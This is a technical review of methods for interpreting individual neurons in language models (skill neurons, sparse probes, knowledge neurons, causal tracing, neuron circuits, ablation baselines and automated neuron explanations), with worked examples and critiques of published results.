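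With random weights, the average overlap was indeed around 0.01, both within a function and between functions. In the trained models, sub-functions of the same function overlapped much more than sub-functions of different functions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training produces groups of neurons that specialise in a function. They argue that similarity between the datasets can't be the main cause, since the random models would then show the same pattern. This control is weaker at ruling out shared topics as the cause, because a random network detects topics poorly and so would show little overlap between two sense pairs that both contrast, for example, physics with everyday life.

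One of Zhang and colleagues' results also counts against the idea that each neuron has a single function. The lists of neurons for knowledge and for tasks overlapped significantly more than in random models, so some neurons are good at both. They report this but still conclude that each neuron is "mainly specialized in a certain function". The evidence supports a narrower claim, that neurons good at one sub-function are more likely than others to be good at another of the same kind.

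The definition of a sub-functional neuron makes multiple memberships unavoidable. Each of the 576 lists contains 1% of the layer, so the average neuron appears on 5.8 of them. A list includes that 1% even if the best neuron for its sub-function is barely better than chance. To show that a typical neuron has one main function, researchers would have to count how each neuron's memberships divide among the three functions and compare the result with chance. The averages for pairs of lists don't contain this information.

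### Reading neurons at a tuned prompt

A neuron's score also depends on where in the input researchers read its activation. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) recorded activations at the positions of a trained prompt placed in front of the text. They used prompt tuning, which adjusts the vectors that make up the prompt until the model does a task, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Their model was RoBERTa-base, which was pre-trained to fill in masked words. With 127 trained vectors in front of a film review, the model filled a masked position with "Positive" or "Negative". Activations at the prompt positions can depend on the review because attention carries information from the review to those positions.

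They turned each neuron into a classifier with a fixed threshold, its mean activation at a given prompt position over the training texts. A higher activation counts as "yes" and a lower one as "no". They measured the accuracy of these answers on separate validation texts and defined predictivity as

max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

For example, suppose a neuron's mean activation is 0.6, and activations above the mean predict a positive label while those below it predict a negative one. Two positive texts give activations of 0.2 and 0.4, and two negative texts give 0.9 and 0.5. Only the prediction for the last text is right, so the neuron's accuracy is 25%. Its predictivity is 75%, because the opposite predictions would have been right three times out of four. The final score uses the best prompt position and averages over five separately tuned prompts. Wang and colleagues call the highest-scoring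 neurons "skill neurons".

The results are the percentages correct on seven tasks with tuned prompt vectors, with random prompt vectors, and with both random prompt vectors and random model weights. For tweets and MNLI, which have three labels, a small classifier combined two neurons.

| Task | Whole model, tuned prompt | Top neurons, tuned prompt | Top neurons, random prompt | Top neurons, random weights |
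|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 32.2 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 |
| News: business or sport | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 |
| Encyclopedia: company or athlete | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 |

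On five of the seven tasks, a single neuron did as well as the whole model. Chance explains little of this, because the validation set for SST-2 contains 13,470 texts. With that many, even the best result from searching every neuron and prompt position would have an accuracy only about two points above 50% if the neurons were uninformative.

A neuron's high accuracy does not show that it produces the model's answer by itself. Tuning shapes the prompt so that the model answers correctly, and a neuron at a prompt position may reflect a decision that many other neurons contributed to. Random prompts are more informative because they have not been trained on the task. With them, the best neuron still reached 78.1% on SST-2, far above the 52.8% from random weights, so pre-training must have made some sentiment information available in single neurons. The tweet results call for caution, because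 with a random prompt the trained model's neurons did no better than those of the random network. Both scored well above the 33.3% expected from guessing among three labels, probably because one label is much more common than the others.

When Wang and colleagues instead took the highest activation over the text's own tokens, as Suau and colleagues had done, they found hardly any highly predictive neurons. A low score from the basic method can therefore mean that the information is at another position rather than missing from the layer.

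"Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models" also tests whether skill neurons merely detect words that reveal the label. It lists the words most and least aligned with the input weights of the top SST-2 neuron and concludes that they don't convey sentiment. However, the least aligned words include "sham", "bogus" and "unnatural", so the list is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. A second, stronger test replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with random words as the model's answers. The ranking of neurons stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, so the scores depend little on which words the model has to produce.

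Wang and colleagues then added random noise to the activations of the top neurons, which reduced accuracy much more than adding it to randomly chosen neurons. On the tweets, adding noise to the neurons that scored highest on film reviews reduced accuracy more than adding it to the top neurons for unrelated tasks. They also froze all but the top 2% of neurons in nine of the model's twelve layers at their mean activations and tuned the prompts again. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.3% on SST-2 and from 76.8% to 70.0% on MNLI. The frozen neurons evidently contribute something, especially to the harder task, but the model keeps much of its accuracy when their activations don't vary from text to text.

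In a follow-up, *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) tested whether the same neurons still predict the label when the texts change slightly. They repeated the search in RoBERTa-base and in the encoder of T5-base. They set the top neurons to zero instead of adding noise, because T5's activations are much larger and the same noise would disturb them less. In both models, this reduced accuracy much more than zeroing random neurons did.

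They then scored the neurons on adversarial texts, which contain typos, synonyms or distracting additions meant to mislead a model. When the task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 37.2% and T5's from 88.7% to 59.2%. In T5, neurons that predicted the labels of the original texts tended to predict those of the altered texts too, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.84 across three tasks. In RoBERTa the correlations were between −0.01 and 0.07, so a neuron's rank on the original texts barely predicted its rank on the altered ones.

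Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model may be more robust if it keeps using the same skill neurons. Two models are too few to establish this, and they mention a simpler reason for T5's advantage, which is that the adversarial texts were designed to fool BERT and RoBERTa. T5 also has many neurons that are almost always inactive, and these rank low on every dataset, which raises its correlations. But the gap between the models remained after Ackermann and Ohmer adjusted for T5's generally higher correlations.

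### Probes that read several neurons

If the model spreads information about a label over several neurons, each neuron alone may predict the label poorly. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses only k neurons. Using a probe with k = 1 is close to the single-neuron scoring above, and raising k shows how many neurons are needed to predict the label well.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied such probes to more than 100 features of text in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Choosing the neurons is the difficult part, because a layer of 3,072 neurons contains about 4.8 billion sets of three, and the best set might not include the best single neuron.

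One shortcut is to rank the neurons by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, and take the top k. Gurnee and colleagues used two more careful methods. For small k, they used an algorithm that provably finds the best set of k among the neurons that pass a first filter. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, then repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and retrained it until k were left. In both cases, they trained a final classifier on the chosen neurons and tested it on new data.

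They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of positives that the probe finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall are more useful separately than as a combined score for working out what a neuron does. A neuron that fires on nearly every positive example but also on many negative ones may respond to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. A neuron that rarely fires on negative examples but misses many positive ones may respond to something narrower. In the largest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found two neurons that don't match standard grammatical categories. One fired on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. The other fired on most verbs, but not on passive ones.

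A group of neurons can predict a label much better than any one of them does alone. In one early layer, three neurons responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as superposition, because the unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron and only "social security" activates all three.

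However, a probe can need several neurons even without superposition. A model might represent "athlete" through separate, easily understood neurons for footballers, swimmers and other groups. A one-neuron probe would then fail and a larger one would succeed, just as with "social security". To tell these cases apart, Gurnee and colleagues recommend checking which neurons fire together. If each neuron represents a different group of athletes, only one should fire for each person. This test fails when a label combines several properties. A probe for "living female footballer" might need one neuron for each of the three properties, and all three would fire together.

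A larger probe also has more room to learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a measure of this called selectivity. For example, they trained probes to label words by part of speech from the internal vectors of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. A probe can do well on these labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

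| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network with 1,000 hidden units could have reached a similar score largely by memorising. The choice of probe also affects comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). This may be because each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

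The simplest scores have the advantage that a threshold on one neuron can memorise almost nothing about the labels. Searching through thousands of neurons makes memorising somewhat easier, and each neuron added to a probe makes it easier still. A control task for neuron scores should therefore use the random labels to choose the neurons again, rather than only retrain the classifier on neurons chosen with the real labels.

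*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, overstates what high selectivity shows when it describes it as a sign that the model really encodes the property. A topic detector, for example, will have high selectivity for word senses because it will predict them well and random labels badly. Low selectivity is ambiguous too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random labels for parts of speech, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper explains that the control score depends on the model as well as the probe, because the model's vectors encode which word is present and a probe can use this to look up the random label.

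A more specific control targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with probes trained on whole internal vectors rather than single neurons. The probes predict whether a vector taken from the model's written reasoning will lead to success when inserted elsewhere. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes score higher than this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen. The same approach would work for single neurons. For instance, if the positive sentences in a dataset tend to be longer, researchers could shuffle the labels only among sentences of similar length.

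### Information that the model does not use

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared the information that can be read from a model with the information the model uses. The neurons they studied are the 768 entries of the word vectors in a multilingual version of BERT, not feed-forward neurons. They ranked these entries by how informative each was about grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender, in nine languages.

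One study compared three ways to rank the entries of a model's activation vector by how well they predict a label. The first trains a linear classifier and ranks the entries by the size of their weights. The second assumes each entry's values follow a bell curve and repeatedly adds the entry that most improves a classifier built on that assumption. The third needs no classifier and ranks entries by how much their averages differ between labels, such as past and present tense.

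Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by the accuracy of a classifier that uses the top-ranked ones, but this mixes the quality of the ranking with that of the classifier. In some tests, a Gaussian classifier using random neurons, or even those ranked least informative, did better than a linear classifier using the neurons it ranked highest, partly because the Gaussian classifier memorised which label went with which word. In other tests, the reverse happened.

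Antverg and Belinkov then tested the rankings without any classifier. They shifted the top-ranked entries of a word's vector from the average for one label towards the average for another, and let the remaining layers predict the word. They counted a prediction as a success if it changed only the property in question, such as "made" instead of "makes". For Spanish gender in the second layer, shifting the 50 entries with the largest differences succeeded 37% of the time. Setting them to zero succeeded 0% of the time and caused errors in only 1% of predictions.

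The bell-curve ranking was best for choosing small sets of entries to read, but it usually did worst in these tests. For English tense in the last layer, its success rate levelled off at 41% after 120 entries, while the linear ranking reached 51% with 60 and the difference ranking reached 46% with 30. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the difference ranking tends to find the entries that the model uses. The test favours that ranking, though, because the shift is proportional to the difference between the averages, so choosing the entries with the largest differences produces the largest shift for a given number of entries. This doesn't explain why the linear ranking beat the bell-curve one, so the results still show a difference between the information that can be read from entries and the information the model uses, although it is uncertain which ranking best finds the entries the model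 uses.

Ackermann and Ohmer also suggest that RoBERTa may not rely on some of its predictive neurons. On their adversarial texts, almost every neuron predicted the labels better than the model did. This is partly an artefact, since predictivity can't fall below 50% and RoBERTa's accuracy did. But they found the same pattern when they used plain accuracy instead.

Even when a model uses a neuron, a high score doesn't show how much the model relies on it. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire almost exclusively in French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest Pythia model, but by only 0.2% in the largest.

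### Scores that change with the corpus

A neuron's score also depends on the texts used to compute it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in BERT's final layer. In one dataset, the examples that activated it most strongly were about the meanings of song titles. In other data, they seemed to be about historical events, or perhaps just to begin with a date. Many neurons had a clear pattern within each dataset, but the pattern changed from one dataset to another. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

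*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* attributes this partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A neuron may respond to a single recognisable thing within one dataset, so its label will look right until someone tests it on another. This problem affects AP as well as lists of top examples. If the positives and negatives both come from Wikipedia, a perfect score doesn't show what the neuron does in dialogue or code. Researchers can test this by choosing a neuron on one corpus and scoring it on a different one with the same labels.

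Gurnee and colleagues found the same problem with two-word phrases. Many single neurons separated a phrase such as "prime factors" almost perfectly from phrases that shared only one of its words. When they tested one of these neurons on a much larger collection of text, it responded to many unrelated phrases. In a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A reader who saw only those top examples would have taken it for a German neuron rather than the mathematical one suggested by the "prime factors" test.

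Rare responses are especially easy to miss when the negatives are a random sample. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. Nearly all the negatives were ordinary tokens on which the neuron did not activate, so its few false positives hardly affected the score. When they counted all its activations, less than half were on titles and the rest were on section headings.

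## Scoring a neuron by its effect on the model's answer

A neuron can separate two kinds of text perfectly and still have no effect on the model's answer. Average precision depends only on the order of the activations, so a neuron that gives 0.02 on every positive text and 0.01 on every negative one scores 1. But adding 0.02 times an output vector of ordinary length rarely changes the answer. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Dense models seem to depend on a larger share of their neurons. For the same rise in error, inneratom-ai had to keep 37.9% of the neurons on each token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest.

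A strong activation doesn't guarantee an effect either. Later layers may not use the direction of the neuron's output vector, other neurons may write the same information, or the neuron may only reflect a result that earlier layers have already computed. Units that look alike can differ in their effect. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, describes ten groups of three to five learned features whose descriptions look similar. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when the researchers lowered its activation. One group, for the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?", had three features that all looked as if they might be about blue. The researchers picked the groups for this property, so they don't show how common it is.

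The size of an effect also depends on how researchers measure it. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and a neuron adds 1 to the score of the correct word. If the correct word leads by 6, removing the neuron lowers that word's probability from 99.8% to 99.3%. If it leads by 0.5, removing the neuron lowers the probability from 62% to 38% and changes the answer. The neuron adds the same amount to the score in both cases, so researchers have reason to measure the difference between the two scores as well as the probability.

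### Knowledge neurons

Ablating neurons one at a time measures their effects directly, but it is slow. BERT-base, a model that fills in masked words, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so testing them all takes 36,864 extra runs per prompt. Gradients require much less computation, because a single backward pass gives the slope of the answer's probability with respect to every neuron's activation. Multiplying a neuron's slope by its activation gives an estimate of the neuron's contribution.

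The estimate fails where the curve is flat. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4. As its activation goes from 0 to 2, the probability of the right answer rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.9, and after that it stays at 0.9. The slope at 4 is zero, so the estimate is zero, although switching the neuron off would lower the probability by 0.6. Integrated gradients solves this problem by averaging the slope over the whole path from zero to the actual activation. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied it to the neurons of BERT-base:

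Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's actual activation, P(v) is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is v, and P′ is the slope of P. In the example, the slope is 0.3 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average slope is 0.15, and multiplying it by the activation of 4 gives 0.6. When only one neuron changes, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much switching that neuron off lowers the probability of the correct answer.

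Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps, and the calculation took 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. That is far too fast for running 20 steps separately on each of 36,864 neurons, so they must have scaled many neurons together. In that case, each score is a neuron's share of a joint effect, which can differ from the effect of removing that neuron alone.

A neuron may score highly on "The capital of Ireland is ___" because it handles the grammar of the sentence. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used several wordings of each fact, with 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts. They called a neuron a knowledge neuron for a fact if it scored more than a fifth of the prompt's highest score on more than 70% of the fact's prompts. If a relation averaged fewer than two or more than five knowledge neurons per fact, they moved the 70% threshold in steps of five points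 until the average fell within that range. Because the procedure fixed the range in advance, the overall average of 4.13 is not evidence that BERT keeps a fact in about four neurons.

For comparison, they ran the same filter on neurons ranked by activation alone.

| | Ranked by attribution | Ranked by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
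| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability after setting the neurons to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change after doubling their activations | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes are relative, so a fall of 29% takes an answer's probability from 50% to about 35%. The right-hand column shows that a neuron's activation reveals little about its effect on the answer. The neurons that fire most strongly are much the same from fact to fact, and removing them barely changes the answer's probability. The left-hand column is weaker evidence that the other neurons store facts. Dai and colleagues chose those neurons because scaling them towards zero lowers the answer's probability, so it is unsurprising that setting them to zero also lowers it.

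They also tested the neurons on more independent text, using web passages that mention both entities of a fact, with the answer masked. The fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these passages and 0.019 on passages that mention only the first entity. For the fact about Ireland's capital, activation was 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on a sentence that calls Dublin an iconic destination. A neuron that responds to the word "capital" could also produce this difference.

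Finally, they tried to rewrite facts. From the output vectors of a fact's knowledge neurons, they subtracted the word vector of the old answer, then added eight times the word vector of a new answer. The new answer became the model's top prediction 34.4% of the time, compared with 0% when they edited random neurons. But this edit can work on any neuron that fires on the prompt, whether or not it stores the old fact, because the neuron then writes the new answer into the residual stream. Other neurons that fire strongly on the prompt would have been a harder comparison than random ones.

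The approach is still in use. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compares ways of locating knowledge neurons and picks a later variant of integrated gradients as the most precise, although it mainly argues that learned features are better units than neurons.

### Locating a fact and changing it

Researchers often check where a model is claimed to store a fact by editing the model there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this check works, using whole feed-forward layers instead of single neurons. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers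 at one token position and measures how much of the probability returns.

They edited the same facts with ROME, a method that changes one layer's output weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with large tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

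Hase and colleagues' edits scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last. This left little variation for a fact's location to explain, which makes the low correlation less surprising. But it also weakens the case for knowledge neurons, because if an edit works almost anywhere, its success is no evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Hase and colleagues did find a relationship when they made the edit resemble the tracing, by adding noise to the input and using the true answer as the target. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did.

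In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) doubted that knowledge neurons hold knowledge. They ran Dai and colleagues' procedure on grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. In BERT, the procedure found a neuron in layer 10 common to "this" and "that", and one in layer 9 common to "these" and "those". Switching off these neurons shifted the model's word probabilities. The procedure therefore finds neurons that make a word more likely across a set of prompts, whether a fact or a rule of grammar determines the word.

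Niu and colleagues also found that changing the activations of knowledge neurons shifts probabilities but rarely changes the top answer, and that the neurons reflect cues such as how often words occur together. They then ran two new tests of ROME's edits. After an edit that makes the model name Rome as the capital of Canada, it should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit about treating a toothache, it should give the same answer about tooth pain. ROME failed both tests. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

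The failures show that the edits are shallow, but they don't show what the unedited neurons contribute. A model might store a fact separately for each direction and each wording, in which case editing one copy wouldn't change the others.

Newer results from Shone and Dunlap suggest a way to reconcile these findings. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable. In the Irish example, one might expect some neurons to promote Irish places and others to promote capital cities, with none holding the whole statement. Removing four of them could then lower the probability of "Dublin" by 29% without changing the answer. A neuron for Irish places would also look much like a record of which words occur together, as Niu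 and colleagues observed. It would help the model recall the capital, but it would probably help with many other predictions about Ireland too, so "capital-of-Ireland neuron" would be the wrong label.

### Circuits of neurons

If many neurons support an answer, researchers have to score them as a set. Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and Schwettmann do this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Their sets, called circuits, consist of neurons at particular token positions and the connections between them. The main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They measure this preference, m, as the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one, and use it to test a circuit in two ways:

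faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

"With only the circuit" means that every neuron outside the circuit is held at its average activation, and m₀ is the preference when all neurons are held at their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with all neurons at their averages, 3.65 with only the circuit, and 0.85 without it. Faithfulness is then 3.15/3.5 = 0.9, and completeness is 0.35/3.5 = 0.1. If the model had a second mechanism for agreement outside the circuit, faithfulness could still be high, but completeness would be high too.

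Part of their result comes from treating a feed-forward layer's activations as the neurons. Earlier comparisons had often used the entries of the layer's output vector, each of which mixes the contributions of many neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which favors aligning meanings with single neurons during training. Nothing similar favors aligning them with single output entries. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

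With integrated gradients, these circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with an attribution method called RelP. It calculates gradients as if certain parts of the model were fixed at the values they have for the current prompt:

- In Swish, RelP fixes the factor that multiplies z (0.95 at z = 3), so the function becomes a straight line.
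- In the normalisation of the residual stream, RelP fixes the divisor.
- In attention, RelP fixes the weights given to earlier positions.

RelP also halves the gradient wherever two quantities are multiplied. If a gated neuron multiplies 2.86 by 2, ordinary gradients credit each factor with the full activation of 5.7, for a total of 11.4. Halving makes the credits add up to 5.7.

A neuron's score is the resulting gradient times Δv, the difference between its activations on the original sentence and on a counterpart such as "The parent". If there is no counterpart, Δv is the activation itself. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients used ten. Because the fixed parts make the gradient approximate, Arora and colleagues tested the circuits by ablation in the original model.

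They chose neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types, and tested them on 40 new pairs. A circuit of around 100 neurons was enough to control the verb, and with about 200, both scores were almost perfect. Circuits made of neurons were now as small and as faithful as those made of autoencoder features. Using neurons also avoids an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which nobody can label. The result held when they chose neurons without counterpart sentences, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported it.

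The count of 200 neurons may leave out some that the model needs to continue "The parents". If the averages come from the same kinds of sentences, a neuron that does the same thing in every sentence can stay at its average and need not be in the circuit. The circuit therefore contains the neurons that distinguish singular from plural. There are also far more connections than neurons. When Arora and colleagues pruned connections, they had to keep about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

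Their second example is a question that takes two steps, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model can go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues used RelP to pick out 257 neurons for this question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, led the model to name the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer, although its descriptions looked just as relevant.

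They chose the 23 neurons and the multipliers by hand, so this example alone doesn't show that the other 234 are equally easy to interpret. They tested a single neuron more systematically, using the one with the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group. They varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions in their dataset. On most questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. Since the neuron works across many states, its role is to help turn a state into its capital rather than to store any one fact. The other groups are similarly general. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words that end in "un".

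### What to put in place of an activation

To remove a neuron's contribution, researchers have to replace its activation with something, and the result can depend on their choice.

| Replacement | Assumption | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero is a normal "off" state | The neuron is usually at 3, and later layers rely on this as a constant |
| Average | The average is neutral | The neuron is always at 0 or 6, so later layers never normally receive 3 |
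| Random noise | The noise destroys the information and leaves the rest of the model working | The noise is too weak to hide the information, or strong enough to disrupt everything |
| Value from a counterpart text | The two texts differ only in the property under test | The counterpart also changes the topic or the length |

Zeroing a neuron whose activation is always 3 can damage every prediction, although the neuron carries no information about the text. Replacing the activation with its average avoids this problem, but the average depends on which texts are used. If every text is about capital cities, a neuron that fires on capital cities has a high average, and replacing its activation with the average changes almost nothing. Researchers can guard against these errors by repeating the test with a different replacement value. If an effect appears only with zeros, it may come from an abnormal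 activation rather than from lost information.

Restoring a neuron in a damaged run, as in causal tracing, can give a different result from removing it from a normal run. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right answer, removing one has no effect, but restoring one repairs the answer. If the answer needs both, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it.

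Backup units are a common reason that ablating a neuron has a small effect. The simplest kind is a second neuron that writes the same thing whether or not the first is ablated. A more troublesome kind changes its behaviour in response to the ablation. Depletion neurons, which remove a direction that they detect, can do this. Suppose the earlier layers give "Austin" a score of 6 and a later depletion neuron removes half of it, leaving 3. Ablating an earlier neuron that contributes 2 reduces the score to 4 before the depletion neuron and 2 after it. The final score falls by only 1, half of what the ablated neuron had added.

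To detect this, researchers can hold the later neurons at their original activations and repeat the ablation. In the example, the depletion neuron would then still remove 3, and the final score would fall by the full 2. Arora and colleagues similarly block the gradient that passes through the neurons in between when they score the connection between two neurons. If a neuron has backups that always write the same thing it does, researchers have to remove neurons in groups, because a neuron that has no effect alone may have a large one once its duplicates are gone.

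A large effect can also mislead, because a neuron may be important for nearly everything the model does. A specificity check tests for this by measuring the effect on other tasks too. In an invented example, a model gets 90% right on both film-review sentiment (task A) and matching questions to answers (task B). Researchers pick the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each task and remove each set in turn.

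| Neurons removed | Accuracy lost on task A | Accuracy lost on task B |
|---|---|---|
| "Task A" neurons | 20 points | 20 points |
| "Task B" neurons | 3 points | 21 points |

Removing the "task A" neurons lowers the score on task A by 20 points, but it hurts task B just as much, so their function must be something that both tasks need, such as recognising the format of the prompt. Looking only at task A would have wrongly suggested that they were sentiment neurons. The "task B" neurons pass this cross-task check, since removing them lowers the score on task B by 21 points and on task A by only 3. A further control would be to remove random neurons with similar activations from the same layers. If that also lowered the score by 20 points on task B and 3 on task A, task B would just be fragile, and the result wouldn't show that the "task B" neurons had a special role in it. Wang and colleagues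 ran a version of the cross-task check on skill neurons by adding noise to one task's neurons and measuring accuracy on another task.

Dai and colleagues did part of such a check when they tried to erase whole relations from BERT. For each of four relations, they took the 20 knowledge neurons that occurred most often among its facts and set their output vectors to zero. They measured the damage using perplexity, which doubles when the typical probability of the right answer halves.

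| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+106.6%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128.2%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Place of work | 58 → 140 (+141.2%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

The neurons are clearly more important for their own relation than for the others on average. However, that average could hide serious damage to a closely related relation, such as citizenship after erasing place of birth. BERT also had little knowledge of birthplaces to lose, since its perplexity of 1,450 before the erasure is like guessing among 1,450 equally likely words.

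A rise in perplexity also doesn't show that the information is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

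## Describing a neuron in words and testing the description

The methods so far need a function to look for, such as a set of labels to predict or an answer whose probability might change. Researchers who don't know what a neuron does can instead show a language model the texts that activate it and ask for a description of the neuron. They can then test the description by using it to predict which new texts will activate the neuron and checking those predictions.

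### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the description and the test. They used GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters:

1. Explain: GPT-4 reads passages that activate the neuron strongly, with each token's activation rescaled to between 0 and 10, and writes a short description.
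2. Simulate: GPT-4 reads only the description and some passages, and predicts the activation at each token. If it gives a 70% probability to "8" and 30% to "6", the prediction is 7.4.
3. Score: a program computes the correlation between the predicted activations sᵢ and the real ones aᵢ over all n tokens.

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / (n σₐ σₛ)

ā and s̄ are the averages, and σₐ and σₛ are the standard deviations. Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 10 and 0. Predictions of 0, 0, 5 and 0 score a perfect 1, because correlation doesn't depend on overall scale. Predictions of 0, 0, 5 and 5 score 0.58.

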